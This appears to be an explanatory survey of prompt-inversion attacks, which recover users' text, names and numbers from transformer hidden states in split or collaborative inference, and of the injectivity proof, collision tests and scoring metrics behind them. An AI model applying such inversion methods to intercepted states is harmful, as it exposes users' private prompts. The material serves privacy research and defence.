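# Recovering prompts from the hidden states of language models

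## What hidden states are and who can see them

Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of neural network that works on lists of numbers rather than text. A transformer turns a prompt, the text a user submits, into one list for each word or piece of a word, then recomputes the lists at each layer before it produces a reply. These lists are called hidden states, though researchers also call them activations, internal states or intermediate representations. Some systems send hidden states between machines, store them, or show them to outside parties, and their builders have often assumed that the states no longer reveal the text. Recovering a prompt means working backwards from the hidden states to the full text or to one fact in it, such as a name or an age.

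*Depth Gives a False Sense of Privacy* (Dong, Meng and colleagues, 2025) mentions two reasons for the assumption: searching for the text that produced a given set of states is a hard optimisation problem, and the deep layers of a model hold highly abstract representations. Several ways of running large models still depend on this assumption for their privacy.

### One prompt through the model

A user might send a language model the prompt "My name is Maria Lopez, I am 47 years old, and my chest hurts at night." A program called a tokenizer first cuts it into tokens, which are words, word pieces, digit groups or symbols from a fixed vocabulary, and replaces each token with its ID number. *Prompt Inference Attack on Distributed Large Language Model Inference Frameworks* (Luo, Yu and Xiao, 2025) gives the example of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model with a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, which receives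 "It is in the spirit" as 1026, 318, 287, 262, 4437. Suppose the prompt about Maria Lopez comes to 20 tokens, with "Maria" fourth and "47" tenth (the space before the number takes a token of its own).

The model then looks up each ID in a table that has one vector, called an embedding, for each vocabulary entry. *Formal Algorithms for Transformers* (Phuong and Hutter, 2022) gives pseudocode for this step and all the later ones. In the GPT-2 design, the model also adds a second vector for the token's position in the sequence, while Llama models encode position later, during attention. Anyone who has the table can recover a token from its embedding by finding the matching entry.

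Each layer updates every vector in two steps. The first, attention, brings in information from other positions. The model computes a query, a key and a value from each vector. To update one position, it uses that position's query q and the key k of each permitted position to give that permitted position a weight proportional to exp(q·k/√d), where d is the number of entries in q. It averages the values using these weights, multiplies the result by another matrix, and adds it to the original vector. Real models run many of these attention computations in parallel in each layer. In the second step, a small feed-forward network processes each vector separately, and the model adds the output to that vector. The result is the hidden state for that layer and position.

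After the last layer, the model uses only the state at the final position, which here is the full stop. It multiplies this state by another matrix and converts the result into a probability for every token in the vocabulary. It then picks a token, appends it to the text and repeats the process.

Which positions count as "permitted" turns out to matter a great deal for recovery. In a decoder-only transformer, the design of the GPT and Llama families, a position may attend to itself and to earlier positions but never to later ones: the model sets the scores of later positions to minus infinity, so their weights are zero. As Phuong and Hutter point out, the first t outputs of such a step depend only on its first t inputs. The feed-forward step does not mix positions at all, so the same is true after any number of layers. If h(ℓ, t) is the state at layer ℓ and position t, and x(t) is the token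 there, then for fixed weights

h(ℓ, t) = F(x(1), x(2), …, x(t)),

with no later token in the formula. Change "47" to "48" and the first nine states stay as they were at every layer. Only the tenth and those after it can move. An eavesdropper who has already worked out the first nine tokens therefore has a single unknown left in the tenth state, the age itself. BERT, an older model in which every position attends to every other, does not have this property.

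The hidden states take up far more memory than the text. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta's paper on its Llama 3 family, lists the 8-billion-parameter model as having 32 layers and a width of 4,096, so each state is a list of 4,096 numbers. A 71-character prompt of 20 tokens produces 81,920 numbers at each layer, which take up 160 KiB at two bytes per number.

| Llama 3 model | Layers | Width | Numbers per layer, 20 tokens | Size per layer at 16 bits |
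|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 32 | 4,096 | 81,920 | 160 KiB |
| 70B | 80 | 8,192 | 163,840 | 320 KiB |
| 405B | 126 | 16,384 | 327,680 | 640 KiB |

### Who receives the states but not the text

Hidden states are small compared with the weights of a large model, so it can make sense to send them over a network. In split inference, a phone or laptop runs the first few layers and a cloud server runs the rest. *What Does the Server See?* (Fan and Wang, 2026) describes the exchange. The device looks up the embeddings, applies its own layers and transmits one state per token. The server applies the remaining layers, computes the probabilities and picks the next token. The transmitted states are all that the server observes of the user's input. Split inference is attractive partly because the device does only a small share of the computing, and partly because the vendor can keep most of its weights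 to itself. Privacy is also a selling point, because the alternative is to send a medical question or a diary entry to the cloud as raw text.

The server in this arrangement still produces the reply, which may well repeat the name and age in the prompt. *Privacy-Aware Split Inference with Speculative Decoding for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a system that closes this gap by keeping two layers at each end of the model on the local device, so that neither token IDs nor embeddings reach the cloud. The paper calls the result "architectural" rather than "computational" privacy so that readers do not mistake the design for a formal security guarantee. That degree of caution seems right to us, because the system still sends the cloud hidden states from close to the input.

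Collaborative inference spreads the layers over more machines, often belonging to strangers. Petals (Borzunov, Baranchuk and colleagues, 2022) runs models such as BLOOM on volunteers' graphics cards, and each volunteer's server holds several consecutive layers. BLOOM has 176 billion parameters and takes up 352 GB at 16-bit precision, so if every card had only 8 GB of memory, a chain would need 44 machines, or 22 with the weights compressed to 8 bits. The user's machine keeps the embedding table, looks up the vectors and sends them to the first server, which passes its results to the next.

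The first server thus receives embeddings that no layer has altered, and since BLOOM's embedding table is public, the server's owner could recover the prompt by looking up the embeddings in it. The system's developers, Borzunov, Ryabinin and colleagues (2023), warned in a second paper, *Distributed Inference and Fine-tuning of Large Language Models Over The Internet*, that servers hosting the first layers may recover client data. They advised people with sensitive data to use only trusted servers or set up a closed network, but did not say how far down the chain of servers the risk extends. Qu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Prompt Inversion Attack against Collaborative Inference of Large Language Models*, treat splitting inference between a device and a cloud as the two-party case of the same arrangement, with similar risks.

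An operator might give an outside auditor the hidden states but withhold the conversations, since deep-layer states are useful for detecting factual errors and attempts to get round a model's safety training. Dong and colleagues point out that the auditor could quietly store the states and try to recover the prompts from them later. They also describe a hardware variant in which part of the model runs inside a trusted execution environment (a sealed area of a processor that the machine's owner cannot inspect) and the states then pass to ordinary hardware outside it.

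Private-computation schemes expose states to run faster. Cryptographic methods can let several parties run a model jointly without any of them seeing the input, but *An Attack to Break Permutation-Based Private Third-Party Inference Schemes for LLMs* (Thomas, Zahran and colleagues, 2025) describes these methods as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. Schemes such as *PermLLM* (2024) therefore reveal some intermediate values in scrambled order. States can also leak unintentionally through stored caches (*When Shuffling Fails*, 2026) or the physical signals of a running device (*Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, 2026).

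Most people who use a chatbot are in none of these situations. They send plain text to a company that runs the whole model, so the company doesn't need to decode hidden states to learn what they wrote. Qu and colleagues exclude proprietary models such as GPT-4 from their study on similar grounds, since customers reach these models through the vendor's interface, with no pool of machines in between. Prompt recovery becomes a concern again if the company passes the hidden states on, or if it deletes the text but keeps the states, believing they are anonymous.

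### What an eavesdropper may have

Nearly all the research assumes an eavesdropper who is honest but curious, or semi-honest, a term from cryptography. Such a party follows the protocol, computing its layers and forwarding the right results, but tries to learn whatever it can from the data it receives. This assumes an attacker with limited power, who does not tamper with the model or the user's session. The attack is also hard to notice, because a server that copies its inputs to disk returns the same answers as one that does not. Qu and colleagues further assume that only one participant is malicious; several who pooled their records would have an easier task.

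The eavesdropper may have the hidden states at every position or only the last one. A server in split inference gets all of them, because it needs them to continue the computation. A party that receives only a summary of the prompt might get just the last. *Language Models Are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) argues that the last state is in principle enough to identify the prompt, but its recovery method needs the state at every position of a layer. The paper leaves an efficient method for the last state alone to future work. A recovery result that assumes all the states may therefore not hold when only one leaks.

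Knowledge of the weights varies more. A white-box eavesdropper knows all the weights that produced the states, and can run any guessed text through the same layers and compare the result with the observed states. This assumption fits the main settings well. In Fan and Wang's version of split inference, the server has the complete model, including the part on the user's device. Volunteer networks mostly run models whose weights anyone can download, and Dong and colleagues note that a Petals server needs access to the whole model to choose which layers to host.

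A grey-box eavesdropper knows some of the weights. Qu and colleagues study the case of a user who has customised a public model with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that keeps each original weight matrix W fixed and adds a correction BA, the product of two much thinner matrices. The user gives each participant only the corrections for its own layers. A malicious participant therefore knows the public model and its own corrections, but has to estimate the corrections for earlier layers along with the prompt.

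A black-box eavesdropper knows none of the weights that produced the states. An auditor might be in this position. But authors use the label loosely. Luo and colleagues call their attacker black-box although it runs the user-side module, including the tokenizer and embedding table, and its own share of the layers. It doesn't know the other participants' modules.

Someone without the weights can make up for much of this by sending queries. In a volunteer network the attacker can join as a user, submit text of its own choosing and record the states that arrive at its own server. Each query yields a matched set of known tokens and states, from which it can train a decoder. Luo and colleagues test three levels of this resource:

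- unlimited queries, with sample text from the same source as the target prompts
- unlimited queries, with sample text from a different source, for instance Wikipedia when the targets come from Reddit
- a limited number of queries and no sample text

Current volunteer networks don't limit queries, so the case where an eavesdropper has limited queries is closer to a commercial service that charges for use. A white-box eavesdropper can compute the states itself, so it needs no queries.

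### Whole prompts, single facts and guesses from the output

Inversion is the attempt to reconstruct the prompt's text. The eavesdropper usually searches for a text whose hidden states are as close as possible to the observed ones. Attribute inference recovers only one fact about the user or the prompt, such as Maria Lopez's age, without reconstructing the wording. Dong and colleagues consider inversion harder, but a successful inversion also reveals any facts stated in the text.

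Qu and colleagues doubt that attribute inference by itself is a practical threat to collaborative inference, because prompts are typically long and may contain several values for one attribute. For example, a prompt that gives the ages of a patient and her two children has no single "age" to recover. This is a fair objection to an attack that returns one label for a whole prompt, but it is weaker when the eavesdropper sees a separate state for every token, or when the prompt is a short form with one name and one number.

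Guessing a prompt from the model's output is a separate problem. In *Language Model Inversion*, Morris, Zhao and colleagues (2023) assume no access to weights or hidden states. They trained a second model to reconstruct prompts from the probabilities that Llama 2 7B, an earlier Meta model, assigned to the next token, and recovered 27% of the prompts in their test set exactly. The typical target is an instruction that a company has placed before the user's text and wants to keep secret, so the attacker is usually the user. The attacker has much less information than a server in split inference, which receives a hidden state for each token of the prompt rather than a single list of probabilities for the whole prompt.

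## Why hidden states keep the whole prompt

Nikolaou and colleagues list several good reasons researchers had to expect a transformer to lose part of its prompt on the way through the layers. Layer normalisation shifts and rescales each vector to a standard mean and spread, so it gives the same result for a vector and for a copy with 5 added to every entry. Attention replaces many values with a weighted average, and different sets of values can have the same average. Each layer adds its result to the vector it received, so the two can cancel. In a network made only of attention layers, the vectors at different positions also become alike extremely fast as depth grows.

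Predicting the token after "my chest hurts at night." doesn't seem to require Maria Lopez's exact age, so the last state could omit it.

The technical points are all correct, but they concern what the parts of a transformer do to arbitrary vectors. A model with a fixed vocabulary and a maximum prompt length can receive only finitely many prompts, which produce finitely many vectors. A function can give the same output for many different inputs and still give a different output for each member of a particular finite set. Squaring, for example, gives the same result for 3 and −3 but different results for 1, 2 and 3.

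In a paper presented at the machine learning conference ICLR 2026, Nikolaou and colleagues proved that, under certain assumptions, with probability one, no two different prompts give a decoder-only transformer exactly the same state at the last position of the last layer. The mapping from prompts to these states is then injective.

### How the proof works

A one-line example has the same structure as the proof. The "model" is f(x) = (x − θ)², with a single weight θ, and the only possible prompts are x = 1 and x = 2. The two outputs are equal when (1 − θ)² = (2 − θ)², which happens only at θ = 1.5. If θ is drawn at random from a bell curve, the probability that it equals exactly 1.5 is zero.

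In a transformer, θ stands for all the weights, and the output is the last state r(s; θ) of a prompt s. For two different prompts s and s′, the proof looks at the squared distance between their last states:

D(θ) = ‖r(s; θ) − r(s′; θ)‖².

The prompts collide wherever D(θ) = 0. Every operation in the network (matrix products, exponentials, division by a positive number, the usual activation functions) is real-analytic, meaning that it equals a convergent power series around each point. Sums, products and compositions of real-analytic functions are also real-analytic, so D is too. Unless a real-analytic function is zero everywhere, its zeros form a set of measure zero, which has no volume, like a curve on a sheet of paper. The two prompts therefore collide either for every setting of the weights or only on such a set.

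To show that two prompts don't collide at every setting of the weights, it is enough to find one setting that gives them different last states. If the prompts end in different tokens or have different lengths, Nikolaou and colleagues set all the layers' weights to zero. Each layer then passes its input through unchanged, so the last state is the last token's embedding plus its position vector. It is easy to choose embeddings and position vectors that make this sum differ between the two prompts.

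The harder case is a pair of prompts with the same length and the same final full stop, such as the Maria Lopez prompt with "47" and the same prompt with "48". For this case, the proof uses weights that switch on a single attention computation in the first layer. The last position puts nearly all its attention on position 10, where the prompts differ, and copies a value from there that is non-zero for "47" and zero for "48". The later layers do nothing, so the difference is still present in the final layer's output. Nobody would train a model with these weights, but the proof only requires that they exist.

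Each pair of prompts therefore collides with probability zero when the weights are drawn at random. The number of pairs is large but finite, so these probabilities sum to zero, and the probability that any two prompts collide is also zero.

This covers a model before training. Training could in principle undo it, by moving a whole region of starting weights onto the thin set where collisions happen. A step of gradient descent replaces θ with θ − η∇L(θ), where L is the training loss and η is the step size. The determinant of this map's matrix of derivatives measures how the step scales small volumes, and a zero would mean that it flattens them. The determinant is again real-analytic, so the authors again need only one point where it isn't zero. They use the point where all weights are zero. Their formulas there give a determinant of

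(1 − η²‖w‖²)^d,

where d is the model's width and w is the difference between a uniform distribution over the vocabulary and the training target. Since w is shorter than 1, the determinant is positive for any step size between 0 and 1. Outside a set of measure zero, then, a training step can stretch and bend a region of weights but cannot flatten it. The same argument applies to each further step, and to training on small batches of data.

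The result extends to earlier layers if the eavesdropper has the states at every position. Two prompts with identical states at every position in layer 10 would have identical last states, because the remaining layers would do the same computation on the same numbers. *Transformer Injectivity & Geometric Robustness* (von Strauss, 2025) treats the last state of each layer separately and finds that, at any given layer, either some pair of prompts has the same last state for all weights, or almost no weights give any two prompts the same last state.

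### What the proof assumes

Most of the assumptions are mild. The model needs a width of at least 4 and at least one attention computation per layer. Its activation functions must be real-analytic, which excludes ReLU because it has a sharp corner at zero. Nikolaou and colleagues checked 18 model families, including Llama 3, Qwen 3 and DeepSeek-V3, and found real-analytic activations in all of them.

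The proof has a more interesting gap in its treatment of position. As written, it relies on learned position vectors like GPT-2's to separate prompts of different lengths that end in the same token. Llama models instead rotate the queries and keys according to position and leave the values unchanged. Injectivity of the last state then fails for prompts made of a single repeated token with no start marker in front. Every position begins with the same vector, so attention averages identical values and returns that value, whatever weights it gives them. The last state after three repetitions therefore equals the last state after thirty, at every layer and for every setting of the model's weights.

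Llama's tokenizer by default adds a marker at the start of the text, which makes the tied prompts' hidden states differ. The exception also wouldn't help anyone hide a real prompt. But it means that the theorem does not carry over automatically from one design to another, and each design needs its own separating example.

The proof also assumes plain gradient descent, but developers usually train language models with Adam, which keeps running averages of past gradients. Von Strauss extends the result to an idealised Adam by treating those averages as extra variables. He leaves out clipping (capping large gradients) and low-precision updates, and says the guarantee may fail where training uses them. He also points out that computers store weights on a finite grid of values. Such a grid has measure zero, so "probability one" can't be taken literally on a real machine.

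Nikolaou and colleagues describe exceptions that someone could build on purpose. If two vocabulary entries have exactly the same embedding, swapping one for the other leaves every hidden state unchanged. Someone could also make two position vectors equal and tune the other weights to suppress every other sign of position. According to the theorem, random initialisation and ordinary training would not produce either exception by chance, but this does not rule them out for any particular set of weights, so one has to examine actual models.

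### Searching for collisions

Nikolaou and colleagues drew 100,000 prompts from Wikipedia, two large collections of mostly web text and a set of Python programs, and compared the last states of every pair, about 5 billion in all. They counted two states as colliding if the distance between them was within about 0.000001. They found no collisions in any model or layer. The table gives the smallest distance between the last states of any two prompts.

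| Model | First layer | Middle layer | Last layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.001 | 0.129 | 0.620 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.002 | 0.187 | 1.274 |
| Phi-4-mini | 0.014 | 1.336 | 9.020 |
| TinyStories-33M | 0.029 | 1.434 | 2.793 |
| Phi-4 (14B), 4-bit weights | 0.010 | 1.025 | 8.759 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, 4-bit weights | 0.005 | 0.465 | 3.975 |

These figures are only a rough guide. The paper gives 0.620 for the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B in one place and 1.274 in another, without explaining the difference. The rise from 0.001 to 0.620 also doesn't show that deep layers separate prompts hundreds of times better, because the vectors get longer with depth. Von Strauss found that the distances between vectors stay roughly stable across layers once he divides by their average length.

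The closest pairs were pieces of Python code that differed only in the line breaks at the end. This is consistent with the theorem, but random sampling is a weak test of whether an eavesdropper could tell similar prompts apart. Few of the 100,000 prompts can have had a near-duplicate in the sample, such as the same medical question with a different age. Two other experiments test this more directly.

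In one test, the authors added every token in the vocabulary to each of the ten prompts whose last states lay closest together, then compared the resulting states. This measures the margin, the smallest distance between the states that two different candidate tokens produce after the same prefix. An eavesdropper who recovers a prompt token by token depends on this margin. The test found no collisions in GPT-2 Small or Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model. The paper reports over 343 billion pairs per model. That fits Gemma, whose vocabulary gives about 34 billion pairs for each prefix, but GPT-2's 50,257 tokens would give only about 12.6 billion pairs for all ten. Either way, the search was exhaustive for those prefixes but gives little evidence about others.

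The other experiment tested whether the last state keeps details that the next token does not need. It used 10,000 different 50-token passages from Wikipedia, each followed by the same unfinished sentence about a quick brown fox, so that the next word was always "dog". If the model kept only what it needed for this prediction, the last states should have been nearly the same. In Llama-3.1-8B, the two closest states were 6.227 apart at the last layer, about ten times the smallest distance in the table. We find this the most persuasive experiment because it bears directly on the intuition that a model would drop an irrelevant age.

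Developers often compress a model by quantising it, which means storing its numbers with fewer bits. Nikolaou and colleagues quantised the weights of three models and still found no collisions. The smallest distances between last-layer states grew by 54% to 109% with 4-bit weights, and by more with 8-bit weights. Quantising the weights changes the model slightly, but the changed model still computes its states with fine-grained numbers.

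Von Strauss rounded the states themselves, which is closer to what happens when a system compresses states to store or send them. He tested Llama 3 and Qwen models with up to 8 billion parameters on prompts from film reviews and web text. At full precision and at 8 bits per number, no two prompts had identical states. At 4 bits, he found 1,713 pairs of prompts with identical states in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, mostly in the deeper layers.

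His explanation is geometric. Two states a distance m apart stay distinct if rounding moves each by less than m/2. Rounding a list of 4,096 numbers to multiples of δ moves it by at most 32δ, so the states cannot collide if 64δ is smaller than m. In the deeper layers, the 4-bit steps were too coarse to meet this condition. His rounding method was crude because it used a single scale per layer, set by the layer's largest number, so a few extreme values made the steps coarse for all the others. A better 4-bit method would probably merge fewer prompts.

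### Present is not the same as recoverable

The theorem rules out a distance of exactly zero but puts no lower limit on how small a distance can be. In the one-weight example, θ = 1.4999 gives outputs that differ by only 0.0002, and they become identical when rounded to three decimal places.

Barbero, Banino and colleagues (2024) proved in *Transformers need glasses!* that certain different prompts give a transformer last states that are arbitrarily close together. The low-precision number formats in common use make this problem worse. Once the difference falls below the format's precision, the model cannot respond differently to the two prompts, which leads to mistakes in tasks such as counting and copying. This result is consistent with the injectivity theorem, which concerns whether the states differ in exact real numbers, not how far apart they are.

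Long prompts may be harder partly because attention averages over tokens. If the last position spread its attention evenly over 1,000 tokens, changing one of them would move the average by only a thousandth of the difference between the old value and the new one. Real attention is far from even, though, and a model can single out one token among thousands. The measurements are mixed. In GPT-2 Small, Nikolaou and colleagues found that the smallest distance between prompts rose with length at first and then levelled off. Von Strauss found that, in the worst 1% of cases, the last state moves less for each changed token as prompts get longer.

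Even a hidden state that is clearly distinct from others may take a lot of computation to decode. The product of two large prime numbers determines the primes, but finding them is so hard that widely used encryption relies on that difficulty. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) says that injectivity likewise guarantees a single correct answer for language models, and that the difficulty is computing it efficiently.

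The difficulty of recovering a prompt depends mainly on which states the eavesdropper has. Suppose the eavesdropper knows the weights and wants a 20-token prompt from a vocabulary of 128,000. With only the last state, trying every prompt would take 128,000^20, or about 10^102, attempts. With the state at every position, the eavesdropper can recover one token at a time, as the theorem paper's recovery algorithm, SipIt, does, in at most 20 × 128,000 = 2.56 million attempts. The 10^102 figure assumes blind search, and a cleverer method might need far fewer attempts, but the theorem does not supply one.

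Later papers sometimes blur the distinction. *Hidden-State Privacy Has an Empty Middle* (Bell, 2026) cites the theorem to call any stored state a "functionally lossless record" of the user's input. It also describes SipIt as reconstructing a prompt from its last state at one layer, although the algorithm needs the states at every position. "Lossless" fairly describes the idealised mathematics, but it is too strong for a single state stored on a real machine and cannot be true for long enough prompts.

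### How much one stored state can hold

A stored state has a limited number of bits. Kuratov, Arkhipov and colleagues (2025), in *Cramming 1568 Tokens into a Single Vector and Back Again*, give the general bound: a vector of d numbers with b bits each can distinguish all token sequences only up to a length of

d × b / log₂(vocabulary size).

We applied this to a hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B ourselves. The state has 4,096 numbers of 16 bits each, or 65,536 bits in all. Specifying one token from a vocabulary of about 128,000 takes log₂(128,000) ≈ 17 bits, so the state has enough bits for roughly 3,900 tokens. Beyond that length, there are more possible prompts than states, so some prompts must share a state. Llama 3.1 accepts prompts more than thirty times as long as this limit. At 8 bits per number, the limit falls to about 1,900 tokens, and at 4 bits to fewer than 1,000.

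The theorem avoids this limit only by treating each entry of the vector as a real number with infinitely many digits. The limit counts every possible sequence of tokens, most of which are gibberish. Ordinary text is more predictable and takes fewer bits per token, so sensible prompts well over 3,900 tokens long might all have different states. Collisions can also start much earlier, because a model doesn't have to use all the available bit patterns. Von Strauss's 4-bit collisions are probably an example, since the prompt lengths he lists go up to only 512 tokens.

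Kuratov and colleagues also tested how much text a single vector can carry in practice. They kept a model's weights fixed and adjusted one input vector by gradient descent until it made the model reproduce a chosen passage with at least 99% of tokens correct. With Llama-3.1-8B, they reached 1,568 tokens for text from books and 792 for random words. The figure is higher for books because the model can predict much of ordinary prose without the vector.

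So one vector can hold several pages of text in a form that the model can read back. But Kuratov and colleagues optimised each vector for a single passage, so a hidden state from ordinary use may not hold as much, or hold it in a form that is as easy to read back. *Progressive Cramming* (2026), a follow-up, links this kind of compression to a loss of capability in the model that uses the vector, which is another reason not to treat these vectors as typical hidden states.

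The limit doesn't apply to an eavesdropper in split inference, because it receives a new state with every token. Each state brings another 65,536 bits, and once the earlier tokens are known, identifying the next one among 128,000 possibilities takes only 17 bits. A prompt of 100,000 tokens is therefore no harder to recover in this respect than one of 20. Recovery at each position depends on whether the margin is larger than the error that rounding or deliberate noise has added to the state.

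## How recovery of text, numbers and names is scored

A reconstruction can be almost perfect as text and still get every number wrong. Suppose the prompt is

"My name is Maria Lopez, I am 47 years old, and my bank account number is 5820."

and an eavesdropper reconstructs

"My name is Maria Lopez, I am 41 years old, and my bank account number is 5826."

If, for simplicity, each word, number and punctuation mark counts as one token, both versions have 20 tokens and differ only at the ninth and nineteenth.

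### Measures of the text

Exact match is the share of prompts reconstructed without error, so this reconstruction scores 0. Papers differ in what they count as an error. *PTP* (2026), which presents a method for reconstructing prompts, requires identical tokens, while *How Much Do Modern Embeddings Reveal?* (Elaasar and Lopes, 2026) ignores capitalisation and strips whitespace.

Exact match is hard to inflate, but it becomes very strict as prompts get longer. If each token is recovered correctly with probability 0.99, independently of the others, a 20-token prompt is recovered perfectly 82% of the time and a 4,112-token prompt practically never. Dong and colleagues recovered a medical prompt of that length with about 87% of its tokens matching, but exact match was zero for all their long prompts.

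A reconstruction that fails exact match can also still contain the sensitive parts of the prompt. In *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States*, a third of the reconstructed ten-token prompts contained an error under the baseline settings, but the errors were mostly in commas and common words such as "the" and "of", and much less often in names or digits. The paper also reports character similarity, which is twice the number of matching characters divided by the combined length of the two texts. The Maria Lopez reconstruction would score 97%.

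Token accuracy is the share of positions where the reconstruction has the right token. It suits an eavesdropper who has one hidden state per token and so knows how long the prompt is. It works less well for methods that generate text freely, because one missing token shifts all the later ones. If the reconstruction left out the opening "My" but got everything else right, including both numbers, its token accuracy would be 0.

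Token precision, recall and F1 avoid this problem by ignoring position:

precision = matching tokens / tokens in the reconstruction

recall = matching tokens / tokens in the prompt

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

A reconstruction containing only the word "Maria" would have perfect precision but only 5% recall. F1 is high only when precision and recall are both high. *Text Embeddings Reveal (Almost) As Much As Text* (Morris, Kuleshov and colleagues, 2023) computes F1 over the set of distinct tokens, so repeated words count once. Other papers count repeats.

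Because F1 ignores word order, a reconstruction that swapped the two numbers, making Maria Lopez 5820 years old with account number 47, would still score 100%. Morris and colleagues tested an older method that outputs an unordered collection of words, and it reached an F1 of 51% but a BLEU score of only 0.3 out of 100.

BLEU, which comes from machine translation, does take order into account. Let p₁ be the share of single tokens in the reconstruction that also occur in the prompt, p₂ the share of two-token runs, and so on up to four, with no run counted more often than it occurs in the prompt. Then

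BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4).

BP, the brevity penalty, is 1 if the reconstruction is at least as long as the prompt. Otherwise it is exp(1 − r/c), where r is the length of the prompt and c is the length of the reconstruction. In the example, the four shares are 18/20, 15/19, 13/18 and 11/17, which gives a BLEU score of 75.9. The wrong age appears in four of the four-token runs and the wrong account number in only two, because the account number is near the end of the sentence.

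ROUGE was designed to score summaries. ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-2 measure the overlap in single tokens and pairs of adjacent tokens, and ROUGE-L uses the longest sequence of tokens that occurs in both texts in the same order, with gaps allowed. ROUGE traditionally emphasises recall, but *Rep2Text* (2025), which decodes a whole text from one hidden state, reports an F1 version of ROUGE under the heading "token-level accuracy", so token accuracy can mean different things in different papers.

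All these measures give a comma the same weight as an account number. *InvBERT* (2021), an early paper on reconstructing text from BERT's vectors, suggests that BLEU might be too imprecise and favors counting only perfectly reconstructed sentences.

### Measures of meaning

Cosine similarity is meant to give credit for a paraphrase. A separate model turns each text into a single vector, its sentence embedding, and the score for two such vectors a and b is

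cos(a, b) = a·b / (‖a‖ ‖b‖).

Vectors that point in the same direction score 1. The result depends on the embedding model, so the example has no single correct score. A crude embedding that counts how often each token occurs gives 22/24, or 0.92.

Trained models can also give high scores to texts that differ in an important way. *Text Corpora as Concept Fields* (2026) reports that adding "not" to a long sentence about the availability of grants left the similarity at 0.98.

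Embedding models are particularly weak on numbers. *Revealing the Numeracy Gap* (Deng, Duan and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 of them on questions such as "Who owns over 15% of the company?", each with two answers that differed only in the number. The correct answer's embedding was closer to the question's 54% of the time, where chance is 50%. With four-digit integers, the average was exactly at chance. This is only indirect evidence about 5820 and 5826, because the task also required the models to represent comparisons such as "over 15%". *Embedding Models Measure in Peculiar Ways* (2026) is more relevant. In 19 of the 24 models it tested, similarity between numbers matched how they are written more closely than it matched their values. For example, 41 is written more like 47 than 50 is, although 50 is closer in value and so a better guess at the age.

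Low cosine similarity scores are misleading too. One older attack that Dong and colleagues tested recovered no correct tokens, yet its output had an average cosine similarity of 0.44 with the prompts. When they moved one attack from layer 2 to layer 8, cosine similarity rose slightly, from 0.94 to 0.96, while exact match fell from 53% to 6%.

BERTScore, a related measure, compares the vectors of individual tokens rather than of whole sentences. Elaasar and Lopes found scores above 87 out of 100 for every kind of prose they tested, even where exact match was only 11%. They warn that such scores do not measure the recovery of names, numbers or personal attributes. *FinNuE* (2025) proposes a sensible test for any such measure, which is whether the score falls as a number moves further from the true one.

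### Measures of names and numbers

The named entity recovery ratio is the share of names, places and similar items in the original text that also appear in the reconstruction. *Sentence Embedding Leaks More Information than You Expect* (2023) used it to check whether recovered words were informative. On a set of casual conversations, one older attack had an F1 of 36% to 41% but recovered at most 0.15% of the named entities, because it mostly returned words like "the" and "my".

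Qu and colleagues count an entity as recovered only if all of it is correct. In their hardest four-party test, token accuracy was 88% but entity recovery was only 66%. Morris and colleagues recovered only 26% of clinical notes exactly, but 89% of the full names in them (the names were fake and had been added to anonymised records). They also score first and last names separately, so when "Rhona Arntson" was recovered as "Rhona Arpson", the first name counted and the full name did not.

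The score also depends on what counts as an entity. The Maria Lopez reconstruction scores 100% if only names count, and 33% if the age and account number count too.

For numbers, whole-number exact match is the share of numbers with every digit right. Per-digit accuracy is the share of digits that are right in their positions. Mean absolute error is the average distance between the guess and the true value:

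MAE = (1/n) × Σ |guess − true value|.

A similar measure is the share of guesses within a set distance of the true value, such as five years for ages. Methods with the same mean absolute error can score very differently on this measure. Suppose one method misses every age by six years, and another gets nine ages in ten exactly right and misses the tenth by 60 years. Both have a mean absolute error of six years, but the first has no guesses within five years and the second has 90%.

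| Measure | Calculation for the example | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Exact match | at least one error | 0% |
| Token accuracy | 18/20 | 90% |
| Token precision, recall and F1 | 18/20 each | 90% |
| F1 over distinct tokens | 16/18 | 88.9% |
| BLEU | fourth root of 18/20 × 15/19 × 13/18 × 11/17 | 75.9 |
| ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L | 18/20 | 90% |
| ROUGE-2 | 15/19 | 78.9% |
| Cosine similarity of token counts | 22/24 | 0.92 |
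| Named entities, names only | 1/1 | 100% |
| Whole-number exact match | 0/2 | 0% |
| Per-digit accuracy | 4/6 | 66.7% |
| Mean absolute error, age | 47 − 41 | 6 years |
| Age within 5 years | 6 is more than 5 | 0% |
| Age within 10 years | 6 is less than 10 | 100% |

An age of 41 still tells an eavesdropper roughly how old Maria Lopez is. The account number is also off by 6, but that distance is meaningless because 5826 belongs to a different customer, just as 9820 would. Distance is therefore a reasonable measure for ages, doses and salaries, but identifiers should be scored on whether the entire number matches exactly. For a PIN, it can also matter whether the right number is among the first few guesses, since a thief may get several attempts.

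Real errors are often more complicated than a wrong digit. In one of Dong and colleagues' attacks, which optimises a guessed input until its states match, the date "2/2/2017" came back as "två017" ("två" is Swedish for "two"). A human reader could guess the year, but not the day or the month, so the result is wrong as a date. Mean absolute error can't be calculated because "två017" is not a date. Per-digit accuracy needs a rule for aligning the characters because the two strings differ in length. If the rule counts digits recovered in the right order, the score is three out of six (0, 1 and 7).

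### From digits to whole numbers

If each digit is right with probability p, and errors are independent, all k digits of a number are right with probability p^k.

| Per-digit accuracy | 2 digits | 4 digits | 16 digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 98% | 96% | 85% |
| 95% | 90% | 81% | 44% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% | 19% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% | 3% |

Multiplying the accuracies at each digit position gives an estimate of the chance of recovering a whole number, so an accuracy that seems high for single digits can be of little use for recovering a 16-digit card number.

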